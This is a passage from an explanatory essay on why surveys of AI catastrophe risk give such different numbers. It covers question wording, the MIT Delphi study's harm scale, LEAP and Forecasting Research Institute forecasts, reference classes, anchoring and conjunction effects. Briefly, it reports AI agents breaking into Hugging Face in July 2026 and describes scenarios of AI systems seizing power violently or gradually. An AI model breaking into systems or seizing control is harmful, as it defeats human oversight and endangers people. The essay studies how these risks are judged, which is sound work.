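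Expected disruption to science is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Suppose the chance of HLMI within 20 years is 30% if there is no disruption, and that any disruption would rule out FAOL. The chance of FAOL would then be 30% times the chance of no disruption. For that to be 2%, people would have to think the chance of science avoiding a major disruption over the next 20 years is less than 7%. Few researchers can be that pessimistic about science and still think human extinction is unlikely.

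The questions asked beforehand may better explain the difference. Before forecasting FAOL, people estimated when machines could fully replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an existing occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics (91 mentions), the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment and media (39).

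Someone who has just named the occupation they think is hardest to automate will find it difficult to say that machines will soon do every occupation. The more hard cases they consider, the less likely "every" seems. For example, if ten occupations each have an 80% chance of being automatable by some date, and the chances are independent, the chance that all ten will be is only about 11%. The chances aren't actually independent, since the same advance in AI would help with many occupations, but the chance for all ten is still lower than the chance for any one of them.

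HLMI also requires machines to master the hardest tasks, and there are far more tasks than occupations, but the HLMI question doesn't prompt people to think of the hardest ones. Considering specific occupations may therefore have corrected a forecast that was too early. Or it may have made people dwell on today's obstacles and forget that AI could remove many of them at once. A survey could measure the effect of these questions by asking half of the HLMI group to name the hardest task before forecasting, and letting half of the FAOL group skip the occupation questions.

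Grace and colleagues also suggest that people may have interpreted the questions differently. They may include physical work when they think about automating occupations but leave it out when they think about tasks. They may also have estimated when employers would use machines for every occupation, although both questions told them to consider only feasibility. The names could encourage this, since "automation of labor" sounds like a change in the economy, while "machine intelligence" sounds like something in a laboratory.

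Adamczewski recommends combining the HLMI and FAOL answers into a single forecast and is moderately confident that this is an improvement. Combining them makes sense if the two questions describe the same event. But if respondents understood them as different events, the combined date wouldn't be a forecast of either.

This difference affects any estimate of catastrophe based on these forecasts. In the previous section, we multiplied a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome by a 30% chance of HLMI within 20 years, and got 1.5%. Using the 2% chance of FAOL instead gives 0.1%, 15 times lower. An analyst might use either event to mark when AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous.

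### Fifty deaths or 800 million

The differences so far are between estimates for similar events, or for events that should be ranked in the opposite order. Surveys also use "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes, so we should expect different answers in those cases.

In LEAP's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. In the same wave, it also asked about a larger catastrophe, the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave this a 1% chance by 2050 if AI progress is slow and a 5% chance if it is rapid.

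These answers are compatible, because the larger catastrophe would kill about 800 million people, while the smaller event requires only about 50 deaths. The gap between the answers therefore isn't an effect of question format. But a journalist who called both events "AI catastrophes" could use real expert estimates to report the risk as 1%, 5% or 62%.

Which group is more worried also depends on the event. Superforecasters gave a higher chance than experts to the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median for extinction caused by AI was about an eighth of the AI experts'. The two projects had different participants, but it is consistent to expect many AI accidents and think extinction is very unlikely.

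The "or" in the question also makes the 62% hard to interpret. A single plane crash can kill more than 50 people, while very few disasters cost $100 billion. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and either could meet the threshold through deaths or through financial losses. The answer therefore doesn't give a separate probability for each type of harm.

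### What counts as a catastrophe in the MIT study

An event description that joins more outcomes with "or" explains much of an alarming result published in June 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts answered anonymously, saw each other's answers and reasons, and could then revise their own, over three rounds between September and November 2025. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years if organizations and governments carried on as usual. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% for power centralization.

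For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. The research group MIT FutureTech has published the scale, which describes each level for ten types of harm. Here are the top three levels for three of the types:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
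| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

If a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts were instructed to use the highest level reached by any one harm. A risk that killed nobody but cost $100 billion would count as catastrophic, while one that killed 900,000 people could count as only severe. Treating a million deaths as equivalent to $100 billion implies a value of $100,000 per life, whereas US government agencies typically use around $10 million or more.

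Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions within a level of their scale may not be equivalent, and that authoritarian lock-in might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million. They also warn that small changes to the scale could move individual risks above or below 10%.

An early version of the scale put the lower limit for catastrophic financial losses at $10 billion. The researchers raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. Under the old limit, anyone who knew this should have rated a catastrophe from those risks as almost certain. The change also left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion now fits neither the severe nor the catastrophic category.

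Experts could disagree about whether the limit applied to a single event or to all the harm over five years. The question was how likely each level of harm was "to occur" from a given risk over that period. One participant, quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land, called the question "severely flawed" because substantial harm had already happened. The participant argued that if generative AI puts 200 graphic designers on $50,000 salaries out of work for a year, the damage already exceeds $1 million, even if everyone else benefits.

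By the same arithmetic, two million such workers losing a year's pay would cost $100 billion and count as a catastrophe. Spread over five years, that's $20 billion a year, or about 0.02% of the world economy. But the scale also describes a catastrophic financial loss as "economic collapse to global economic collapse", which doesn't fit a loss that small. An expert who relied on that description would give a much lower probability than one who relied on the dollar figure.

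Total losses can easily reach the limit, as crime shows. In LEAP's ninth wave, the median expert expected Americans to report $25 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2026, and more in later years, even if AI progress is slow. That adds up to more than $125 billion by the end of 2030. AI won't cause all of these losses, but the total excludes unreported losses and losses in other countries.

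Press coverage can make this broad definition sound like a prediction of mass death. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a 20% chance that, within five years, AI will either acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do enough harm to "kill millions". The article gives the full definition a few paragraphs later, including the $100 billion and the "intangible" harms. The experts never gave a separate probability for a million deaths, and some of them may have been thinking mainly of financial losses or harm to democracy.

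### Why the MIT and LEAP figures don't match

Both studies use a $100 billion threshold, but the MIT study's catastrophe required a million deaths, while LEAP's event required 50. LEAP's experts gave their event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, which implies roughly a 15% chance by 2031. The MIT experts still gave each of four separate risks a higher probability than that by 2030.

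That would make no sense if the two groups had the same beliefs and understood the questions the same way. But the questions differ in ways that could raise the MIT figures. LEAP asked about an event, while the MIT experts could count harm that builds up slowly. The MIT scale also included eight other types of harm, such as a "global loss of privacy", that could reach the catastrophic level without any deaths or financial loss.

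The studies also summarize answers differently. LEAP reports the median, while Saeri and colleagues report the mean, which a few very high answers can raise. Each MIT expert rated only risks they said they knew about, and people who specialize in a risk may be unusually worried about it. Finally, spreading points evenly over five levels would put 20% on catastrophe, close to the two highest figures in the study. We can't tell how much partition dependence contributed to those figures, but experts who were unsure what would happen could easily have split their points almost evenly.

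The comparison with the larger catastrophe is even less exact. Saeri and colleagues say that their results are broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. In a footnote, they add that forecasts from tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but are hard to compare with their own results because the tournaments used a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths. The study's 21.5% is more than 60 times the top of the tournament range.

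The definition also matters for what governments should do. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. That's persuasive if catastrophe means a million deaths, but much less so if it means $100 billion in total losses worldwide, which may be smaller than the economic benefits of AI over the same period.

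The scale could also lower answers. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves, but none of the ten types of harm covered AI systems. The instructions told experts to use the human and civil rights column and adjust it. Several replied that their ratings reflected confusion about this rather than a judgement of the risk's importance. The researchers left these ratings out of their main figures and warned readers not to treat the low numbers as a sign the risk is unimportant.

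### At least as bad as a nuclear war

A survey can also define a catastrophe by comparing it with a reference event. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's chatbots. They asked whether respondents agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Among those who took a side, 36% agreed or weakly agreed.

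The survey ran in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The results come from 327 researchers, about 5% of those who qualified by publishing at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. They were disproportionately American, and the largest share had found the survey through Twitter.

The statement drew a lot of criticism. Some respondents thought "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and said they would have agreed with something milder. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% underestimates how many researchers are seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. That may well be true, but it doesn't make 36% too low as a measure of agreement with the statement itself, because respondents who worried only about smaller disasters answered correctly by disagreeing.

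Others objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions at all. They held people responsible for what an AI system does, because people choose its training data and design and decide where to use it. Someone with this view could expect a catastrophe involving AI and still reject the statement. ESPAI's wording about "future AI advances" avoids this problem because it doesn't specify who or what makes the fatal decision.

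The 36% is also a share of people, so it can't be compared with the medians in ESPAI or LEAP. "Plausible" has no agreed probability, so two researchers who both see a 1% chance might answer differently. Nuclear war isn't a precise threshold either, since estimates of how many people it would kill vary widely. The comments suggest that more people would have agreed to a statement about, for example, "a catastrophe as bad as a major pandemic", but the survey used only one version of the statement, so it can't show how many more.

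### A ruined world or a world without human control

Precise definitions can cause disagreements too. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration, mentioned earlier, brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Its main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. By the end, the concerned group's median estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

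The organisers counted human extinction and "unrecoverable collapse" as existential catastrophes. A collapse qualified if either the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the human population stayed below one million. Either condition had to begin before 2100 and last at least a million years.

After the institute announced the results, one reader worried about AI objected that this definition probably covered only about a quarter of the existential risk they expected from AI. The reader argued that if AI systems took over the world, the economy would probably grow enormously, and the systems might well keep some humans alive. For example, AI systems could seize power violently, kill billions of people, and leave the survivors a tiny share of the world's resources. Or they could gain power gradually through trade and politics without killing anyone. Neither case would meet the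 definition, even though humanity would permanently lose control of its future in both.

One of the organisers replied that they had wanted a broader definition, closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which includes the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They dropped it because they couldn't find a satisfactory test for whether that potential had been destroyed. Their advisers from the concerned side thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. The institute acknowledges in its summary that better definitions might change the results.

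The project asked about other bad outcomes as well, and the gap between the groups changed a great deal:

| Outcome | Concerned group | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| More than 60% of humans die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

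The severe effects in the last row are extinction, a major fall in population, and very low self-reported well-being. The two groups nearly agree on that row, but it has both a much later deadline and a wider range of outcomes than the first row, so we can't tell which difference contributes more to the agreement. The later deadline must explain some of it. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. An outcome that depends on AI being in charge would therefore mostly fall after 2100 for the sceptics and before then for the concerned group.

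A numerical definition lets everyone forecast the same event, but it can leave out much of what they fear. ESPAI instead used the phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which would probably cover a booming world run by AI systems, but respondents had to decide for themselves what it meant. The same person could therefore give, for example, a 20% chance of catastrophe in ESPAI and a 5% chance in the adversarial collaboration without changing their mind.

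## When is a past event evidence, and when is it only an anchor?

The survey of NLP researchers used nuclear war to define how severe a catastrophe had to be. People also use past events to judge how likely a catastrophe is, and sometimes they should. If two of the last hundred rockets of some type exploded, for example, that is useful evidence about the next launch. But a past event can also shift an estimate just by bringing a number or image to mind, as the death tolls did in the lethal-events study.

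One way to tell evidence from an anchor is to check whether mentioning the event changes the estimates of people who already knew about it and how often it happens. Someone who already knows that lightning kills 1 person in 300,000 learns nothing from reading it at the top of a survey, so if their estimate of AI risk falls anyway, the figure is acting as an anchor. Someone who didn't know the figure may learn something about lightning from it, but they learn nothing about AI.

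Researchers could quiz people on the rates of the reference events a week before the survey, then show a list of the events to a random half of those who answered correctly. Learning the rates couldn't explain a difference between the two halves' estimates, but people taking the list as a hint about what the organisers expect still might. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI risk.

New information isn't always relevant. Someone who reads for the first time about the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs might well raise their estimate of AI risk, but whether they should depends on how much AI resembles an asteroid.

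### Choosing the class

In reference-class forecasting, the forecaster finds past cases that resemble the new one, calculates how often the outcome occurred, and adjusts that fraction for whatever is different this time. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that this "outside view" is much more likely to give a realistic estimate than reasoning from the details of the case. The method's weak point is the choice of which past cases to count, especially for AI.

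Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected rates from several classes that an AI more capable than humans might belong to. These are some of the results for the first fifty years after such an AI arrives:

| Class | Rate | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species that die out | 0 | 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
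| Newly dominant species | Share of resources the species takes over | 1 in 13 billion | 50% | 5.99% | 0.0141% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Chance of human extinction | 0 | 0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |

Both means give more weight to the rates Freitas-Groff finds more plausible. The arithmetic mean for species that die out is about 1,200 times the arithmetic mean for known extinction threats. Freitas-Groff stresses that the figures are rough, and a later table in the same document lists the two means for species that die out as 8.24% and 0.907%.

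There are also choices to make within each class. The 67% is the share of large-animal genera that died out soon after humans arrived. Using this figure means treating humans as the only relevant newcomer. But other great apes are intelligent too, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, they have never wiped anything out. With the same fossil evidence, averaging over the four genera of great apes gives 17%, and averaging over all 72 primate genera gives 0.9%.

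The top row is zero on the assumption that an AI would move at the same pace as humans, who took thousands of years to kill off the large animals. At that pace, an AI would cause no extinctions in its first fifty years. Freitas-Groff gives weight both to this zero and to a calculation that compares amounts of computing, in which an AI could do the equivalent of those thousands of years of activity within fifty years.

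Even the choice of average changes the result. The arithmetic mean for species that die out is 13 times the geometric mean. Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next-lowest rate because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero.

Threatening inventions pose a different problem, since no invention has ever caused human extinction and the raw rate is zero. Freitas-Groff therefore starts from a prior, an assumption about the rate before looking at any cases, and updates it on the record. With the prior in the table, the estimate after *n* inventions that didn't cause extinction is:

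estimated chance = 0.5 ÷ (n + 1)

This gives 0.61% for 81 inventions and about 6% for seven. With no extinctions to count, the estimate depends mostly on the assumptions. Counting a few broad categories of invention instead of individual inventions makes it ten times as high. Another common prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the start, roughly doubles the estimate for 81 inventions to 1.2%.

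Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep answering with a class that supports its view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. For example, people who think mainly about what humans did to other animals should be more worried about AI.

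That's a reasonable defence, but the classes give Freitas-Groff a wide range of estimates for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The range excludes the graduates' 1 in 30 million, even though that estimate had a later deadline. It includes both the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, so it can't settle their disagreement. Freitas-Groff also recommends reference classes partly because they anchor people "in the right ballpark", but a class that matches AI poorly would anchor them too high or too low.

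### Floods that nobody remembers

Some people think the lack of any precedent for extinction makes estimates too low. The argument goes back to research on floods. The geographer Robert Kates concluded in *Hazard and choice perception in flood plain management* (1962) that people on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience". They seemed to worry only about losses up to those of the worst flood they had recently lived through.

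Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, extends this to human extinction. Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, writes that people turn down flood insurance even when subsidies make it very cheap. He also cites a 1978 finding by Burton and colleagues that dams and levees raise average yearly flood damage. They prevent small floods, which apparently makes people feel safe enough to take fewer precautions, so the floods that do come are far more destructive. If people treat the disasters they remember as the worst that can happen, they may underestimate the risk of extinction, which nobody can remember.

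Professionals can make the same mistake with a formal model. Yudkowsky gives the example of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose founders included two winners of the Nobel Prize in economics. In 1998, markets moved in ways that had a negligible probability under the fund's historical model, and the fund lost more than $500 million in one day.

The flood research is reasonable evidence that people prepare badly for disasters larger than any they have seen. It's weaker evidence about the probabilities they would state, because a homeowner with a fairly accurate idea of the risk may still turn down insurance if they expect the government to pay for repairs. Extending the finding from floods to extinction is also an analogy, and Yudkowsky says only that people "may tend" to underestimate the risk. The lack of a precedent doesn't lead everyone to say zero, since the median American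 in the Rethink Priorities survey put extinction from AI at around 15%. That figure could still be too low, but there is no true rate to compare it with.

### Newspapers and films

Others worry that dramatic events and stories make estimates too high. The best evidence is a 1979 study by Barbara Combs and Slovic, who counted reports of deaths in two newspapers. Yudkowsky reports that people's errors about causes of death correlated with the papers' selective coverage at 0.85 and 0.89. People overestimated the causes that the papers overreported. The correlations don't prove that newspapers caused the errors, because editors may choose stories about what readers already fear.

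The evidence about fiction is much weaker. Yudkowsky cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained that the US government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism, at the expense of emergency services that could help in any disaster. Schneier was criticizing government spending and didn't measure whether films had changed anyone's estimates.

Polls about human extinction give a rough idea of how precedents and films might affect estimates of risk. In 2023, 70% of Americans told YouGov that nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 67% said the same of a world war. The figure was 44% for AI and 25% for an alien invasion, the lowest of the nine threats. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents could pick up to three likely causes of extinction, and the top choices were nuclear war (55%), climate change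 (34%) and a pandemic (26%).

People have seen smaller versions of every threat near the top of these lists. They have never seen an alien invasion, and it ranks low despite decades of films about it, so films alone don't seem to make a threat look likely. But the polls can't show that precedents raise a threat's ranking because they are easy to recall. Nuclear weapons exist and, as far as anyone knows, hostile aliens don't, which is a good reason to rank nuclear weapons higher.

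The lack of precedents would lower estimates of AI risk and vivid films would raise them, but neither the flood research nor the newspaper study measured how strong either effect would be for AI. An analyst who raises the researchers' 5% to correct for missing precedents, or lowers it to correct for *The Terminator*, is guessing at both the direction and the size of the correction.

### What survival can show

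Humanity has survived for a few hundred thousand years, but this may be weaker evidence that extinction is unlikely than it seems, because only survivors can look back at the record. People on a dangerous planet that got lucky would see the same record of survival as people on a safe one. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. How much it weakens the evidence is disputed, since after a long time there should be many more survivors on safe planets than on dangerous ones. The extinction rate of other mammals, used earlier to check the graduates' answers, largely avoids the problem because people can count the species that died out.

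Freitas-Groff points out that the effect is small for recent human-made dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, because it has had so little time to operate. But surviving for a short time doesn't rule out a substantial annual risk. If nuclear weapons had a 1% chance of ending humanity each year, the chance of surviving 80 years would still be 45%. If a new danger had a 5% chance each year, the chance of surviving the first five years would be 77%. An AI able to wipe out humanity may not exist yet, in which case there is no record of surviving one.

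Yudkowsky describes an investment with the same property. It has a 98% chance of earning $10 and a 2% chance of losing $1,000, so it loses about $10 each time on average. Someone who makes it 30 times has a better than even chance of winning every time, and would then probably conclude that it was a safe way to make money.

Near misses are more informative than extinctions because survivors can count them. Yudkowsky mentions the Toba eruption as a candidate, which happened about 75,000 years ago and may have left only a few thousand humans. It happened long before writing existed, so it can affect only the estimates of people who have read about it.

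### Did a real incident change the estimates?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. People could previously only imagine such an event, so one might expect it to change estimates of catastrophic risk.

The best way to find out would be to ask the same people the same question before and after the break-in. LEAP has answers from before it, because its ninth wave, which included the question about AI killing more than 10% of humanity, closed on 10 June. The next wave covered AI's benefits, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The institute doesn't appear to have published a repeat of the catastrophe question since the break-in.

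An earlier repeat of the survey gives some idea of how much the panel's views change over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts that 264 experts and superforecasters made in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026. They predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 10 to the rise of humans. The experts' average rose by 0.2 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39, while 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first forecast. Any change after July would have to stand out from this drift.

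Public opinion polls were taken both before and after the break-in, but they are hard to compare. In an October 2025 Yahoo and YouGov poll, 53% of Americans said AI was likely to destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). At the end of May 2026, only 27% of registered voters thought human extinction from AI was likely (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). Since these two pollsters' results differed by 26 percentage points before the break-in, a similar difference between a poll from before it and one from after would be weak evidence that the break-in changed opinion.

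The later polls found high levels of concern. In mid-September, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) puts the share at 63%. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But being concerned about an outcome is a much lower bar than thinking it likely, since someone can be concerned about a 1% risk.

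For years, YouGov has used the same wording to ask how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 46% in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and 43% that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% for late 2024, and YouGov found that the share rose again between March and June 2025. Concern therefore fell by ten points and partly recovered without any event like the break-in.

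Concern about AI has since divided along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. If the break-in had worried everyone who heard about it, concern should have risen in both groups. Perhaps the two groups followed different news, or liberals came to distrust AI companies for other reasons.

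The timing makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the break-in. On 8 September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused the company and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Within days, another Anthropic researcher gave the estimate of over 10% mentioned at the start. The September polls came days or weeks after these warnings, but about two months after the break-in.

Quinnipiac has one comparison that spans the summer. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. That question is about daily life, so it could easily miss a growing fear of extinction. Even after the break-in, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

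### How far should an incident move an estimate?

A change in the estimates wouldn't show that people had overreacted. Probability theory gives a rule for how much someone should learn from an incident:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the incident if AI will cause a catastrophe ÷ chance of the incident if it won't)

Suppose a researcher gives AI catastrophe a 2% chance and thinks a break-in like this was twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. The break-in then doubles the odds of catastrophe, and the estimate should rise to about 4%. To reach 20%, the researcher would have to think the break-in was about 12 times as likely in the dangerous world. Since no probability exceeds 100%, the chance of such a break-in in a safe world could then be at most about 8%.

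How much a break-in by an AI agent should change someone's estimate of catastrophic risk depends on what they expected beforehand. Someone who was sure that AI agents would eventually break into something, whether or not AI ends in catastrophe, has learned almost nothing and should hardly change their estimate, while someone who thought this would never happen has learned more. If estimates rose sharply among people who had confidently predicted such incidents, that would suggest the break-in had mainly made the danger easier to picture.

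An incident can also be a good reason to lower an estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some forecasters in LEAP's ninth wave expected warning events to lead governments to require safeguards before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. An early and fairly harmless warning could therefore reduce their estimates. But Kates's work on flood plains suggests that people might also become calmer for a less reasonable reason, by taking the break-in, in which nobody died, as a guide to how bad AI incidents can get.

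Hindsight can also distort what people learn from a past event. Yudkowsky describes a 1995 experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski in which people judged whether a city should have hired someone to watch a drawbridge that could cause a flood. They were told to call the city negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10%. Of those given only the information the city had at the time, 24% found it negligent, compared with 57% of those told that a flood had happened. When people were told about the flood but asked to ignore it, 56% still found the city negligent.

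Those people may have been right that floods were more common than they had supposed, but they were wrong to believe the city could have known it. Similarly, a person could learn something real from the Hugging Face break-in and still raise their estimate too much. Hindsight can also make people learn too little, because someone who now feels they saw the break-in coming sees no reason to change their mind.

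LEAP could separate some of these effects by repeating its catastrophe question and describing the break-in to a random half of the panel just before they answer. Most panellists will already know about it, so the description should barely change their estimates unless vividness matters. If the other half also gave higher estimates than in June, and still did a year later, that would look more like learning, although they could have learned the same thing from other news about AI.

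## Do detailed scenarios change the forecasts people give?

The break-in at Hugging Face was a real event, so people could learn something from it. Reading an invented scenario may also raise a person's forecast, for a good reason or a bad one. A step-by-step account of an AI catastrophe may describe a route to disaster that the reader had overlooked, which is a good reason to think disaster more likely. But the account also makes disaster easier to picture, and that can raise an estimate even if the reader learns nothing new, an effect known as availability.

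### Imagining an outcome

Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. In results published in 1978, those who had imagined a Carter victory gave Carter a better chance than those who had imagined a Ford victory did. Carroll found a similar effect when students imagined a good or a bad season for the University of Pittsburgh's football team, although neither exercise gave participants new evidence about the voters or players.

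Imagining an event can also lower people's estimates of how likely it is. In a 1985 study, Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students at Arizona State University that a disease was spreading on campus. The researchers had made the disease up. Some students read that it caused headaches, muscle aches and low energy. Others read that it caused an inflamed liver, a malfunctioning nervous system and a vague sense of disorientation. In each group, some students only read the description, while the rest also had to imagine having the disease. Everyone then rated their chance of catching it.

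Imagining the familiar symptoms raised the ratings, but imagining the obscure ones lowered them. Students who struggled to picture an inflamed liver seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that they wouldn't get one. Similarly, a researcher who tries and fails to work out exactly how software could kill eight billion people may mistake that failure for proof that it won't happen.

These ratings could have changed because people used the scale differently, as in the scale-distortion account of anchoring. But Cialdini also worked on an experiment, published in 1982, that measured behavior. Some residents of an American city heard about the benefits of cable television, and others imagined themselves enjoying those benefits. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second. Scale distortion can't explain this difference, although imagining the benefits may have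 made cable more attractive rather than making subscribing seem more likely.

### The flood and the earthquake

A scenario also supplies causes, which may raise people's estimates. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chance of a disaster in the following year. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause a flood and drown more than 1,000 people. The geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood.

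Any flood that counts under the second question also counts under the first, so the second can't have a higher probability. People make the conjunction error when they give two things together a higher probability than one of them alone. The same pattern appeared in ESPAI, where the question about losing control of AI got higher answers than the broader question about AI advances.

Professional forecasters made the error too. At a 1982 forecasting congress in Istanbul, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their mean estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. Their mean estimate was 0.47%, more than three times as high.

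The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break in relations. People who consider the break alone have to think of reasons themselves, and may not think of Poland. The story may have made 0.47% too high, or the people who got no story may have overlooked a real danger, making 0.14% too low. Comparing the groups shows only that their answers are inconsistent.

The same is true of long scenarios about AI. If a scenario has ten dated events in a particular order, the chance that all ten will happen that way is close to zero, and every extra detail lowers it. A reader who thinks the story is probably how things will go has made the conjunction error. But the story may give them good reason to think disaster in general is more likely than they had supposed, if it includes a plausible route they hadn't considered.

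### Listing the parts

Tversky and Derek Koehler explained many such results in 1994 with support theory. In this theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind when someone reads it:

judged probability of A = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for the alternative)

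Suppose "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 for some respondent and "no AI catastrophe" has a support of 19. The respondent will answer 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. If the question instead mentions engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and loss of control, the respondent thinks of more evidence for a catastrophe. If this raises the support for a catastrophe to 3, the answer becomes 3 ÷ 22, or about 14%, even though the event is the same.

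Tversky and Koehler asked students about the causes of death of a randomly chosen American. The average answer for natural causes was 58%. But when students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32% to 53%. Together, the separate estimates added up to 126%.

Experts are also affected. In 1995, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave doctors a description of a young woman with abdominal pain. One group assigned probabilities to two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50%. A second group saw the same list with three more diagnoses, which "none of the above" had covered in the first version. The second group gave these three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, when the total should still have been 50%.

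People also fail to notice when a list leaves things out. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start and asked how often each was to blame. People attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major causes from the diagram, that figure should have risen to 46.8% to cover them, but it rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. An AI survey that names cyberattacks and weapons but puts everything else under "other" will probably produce too low an estimate for "other".

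The effect makes it risky to combine separate estimates. In the MIT study, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. They aren't independent, because one disaster could count under several headings. Even allowing for this overlap, the experts might have given a much lower figure if the researchers had asked a single question about any catastrophe caused by AI.

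Listing examples of an event doesn't always raise people's estimates of its probability. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that the effect depends on which examples the question names. When they asked about the chance of dying from disease, naming common causes of death ("heart disease, cancer, stroke or any other disease") made little difference, but naming less typical ones ("pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease") lowered the answers, even though both lists cover every disease. People apparently judged the whole category by the less typical examples. A question that illustrated "AI catastrophe" with far-fetched examples could lower estimates in the same way.

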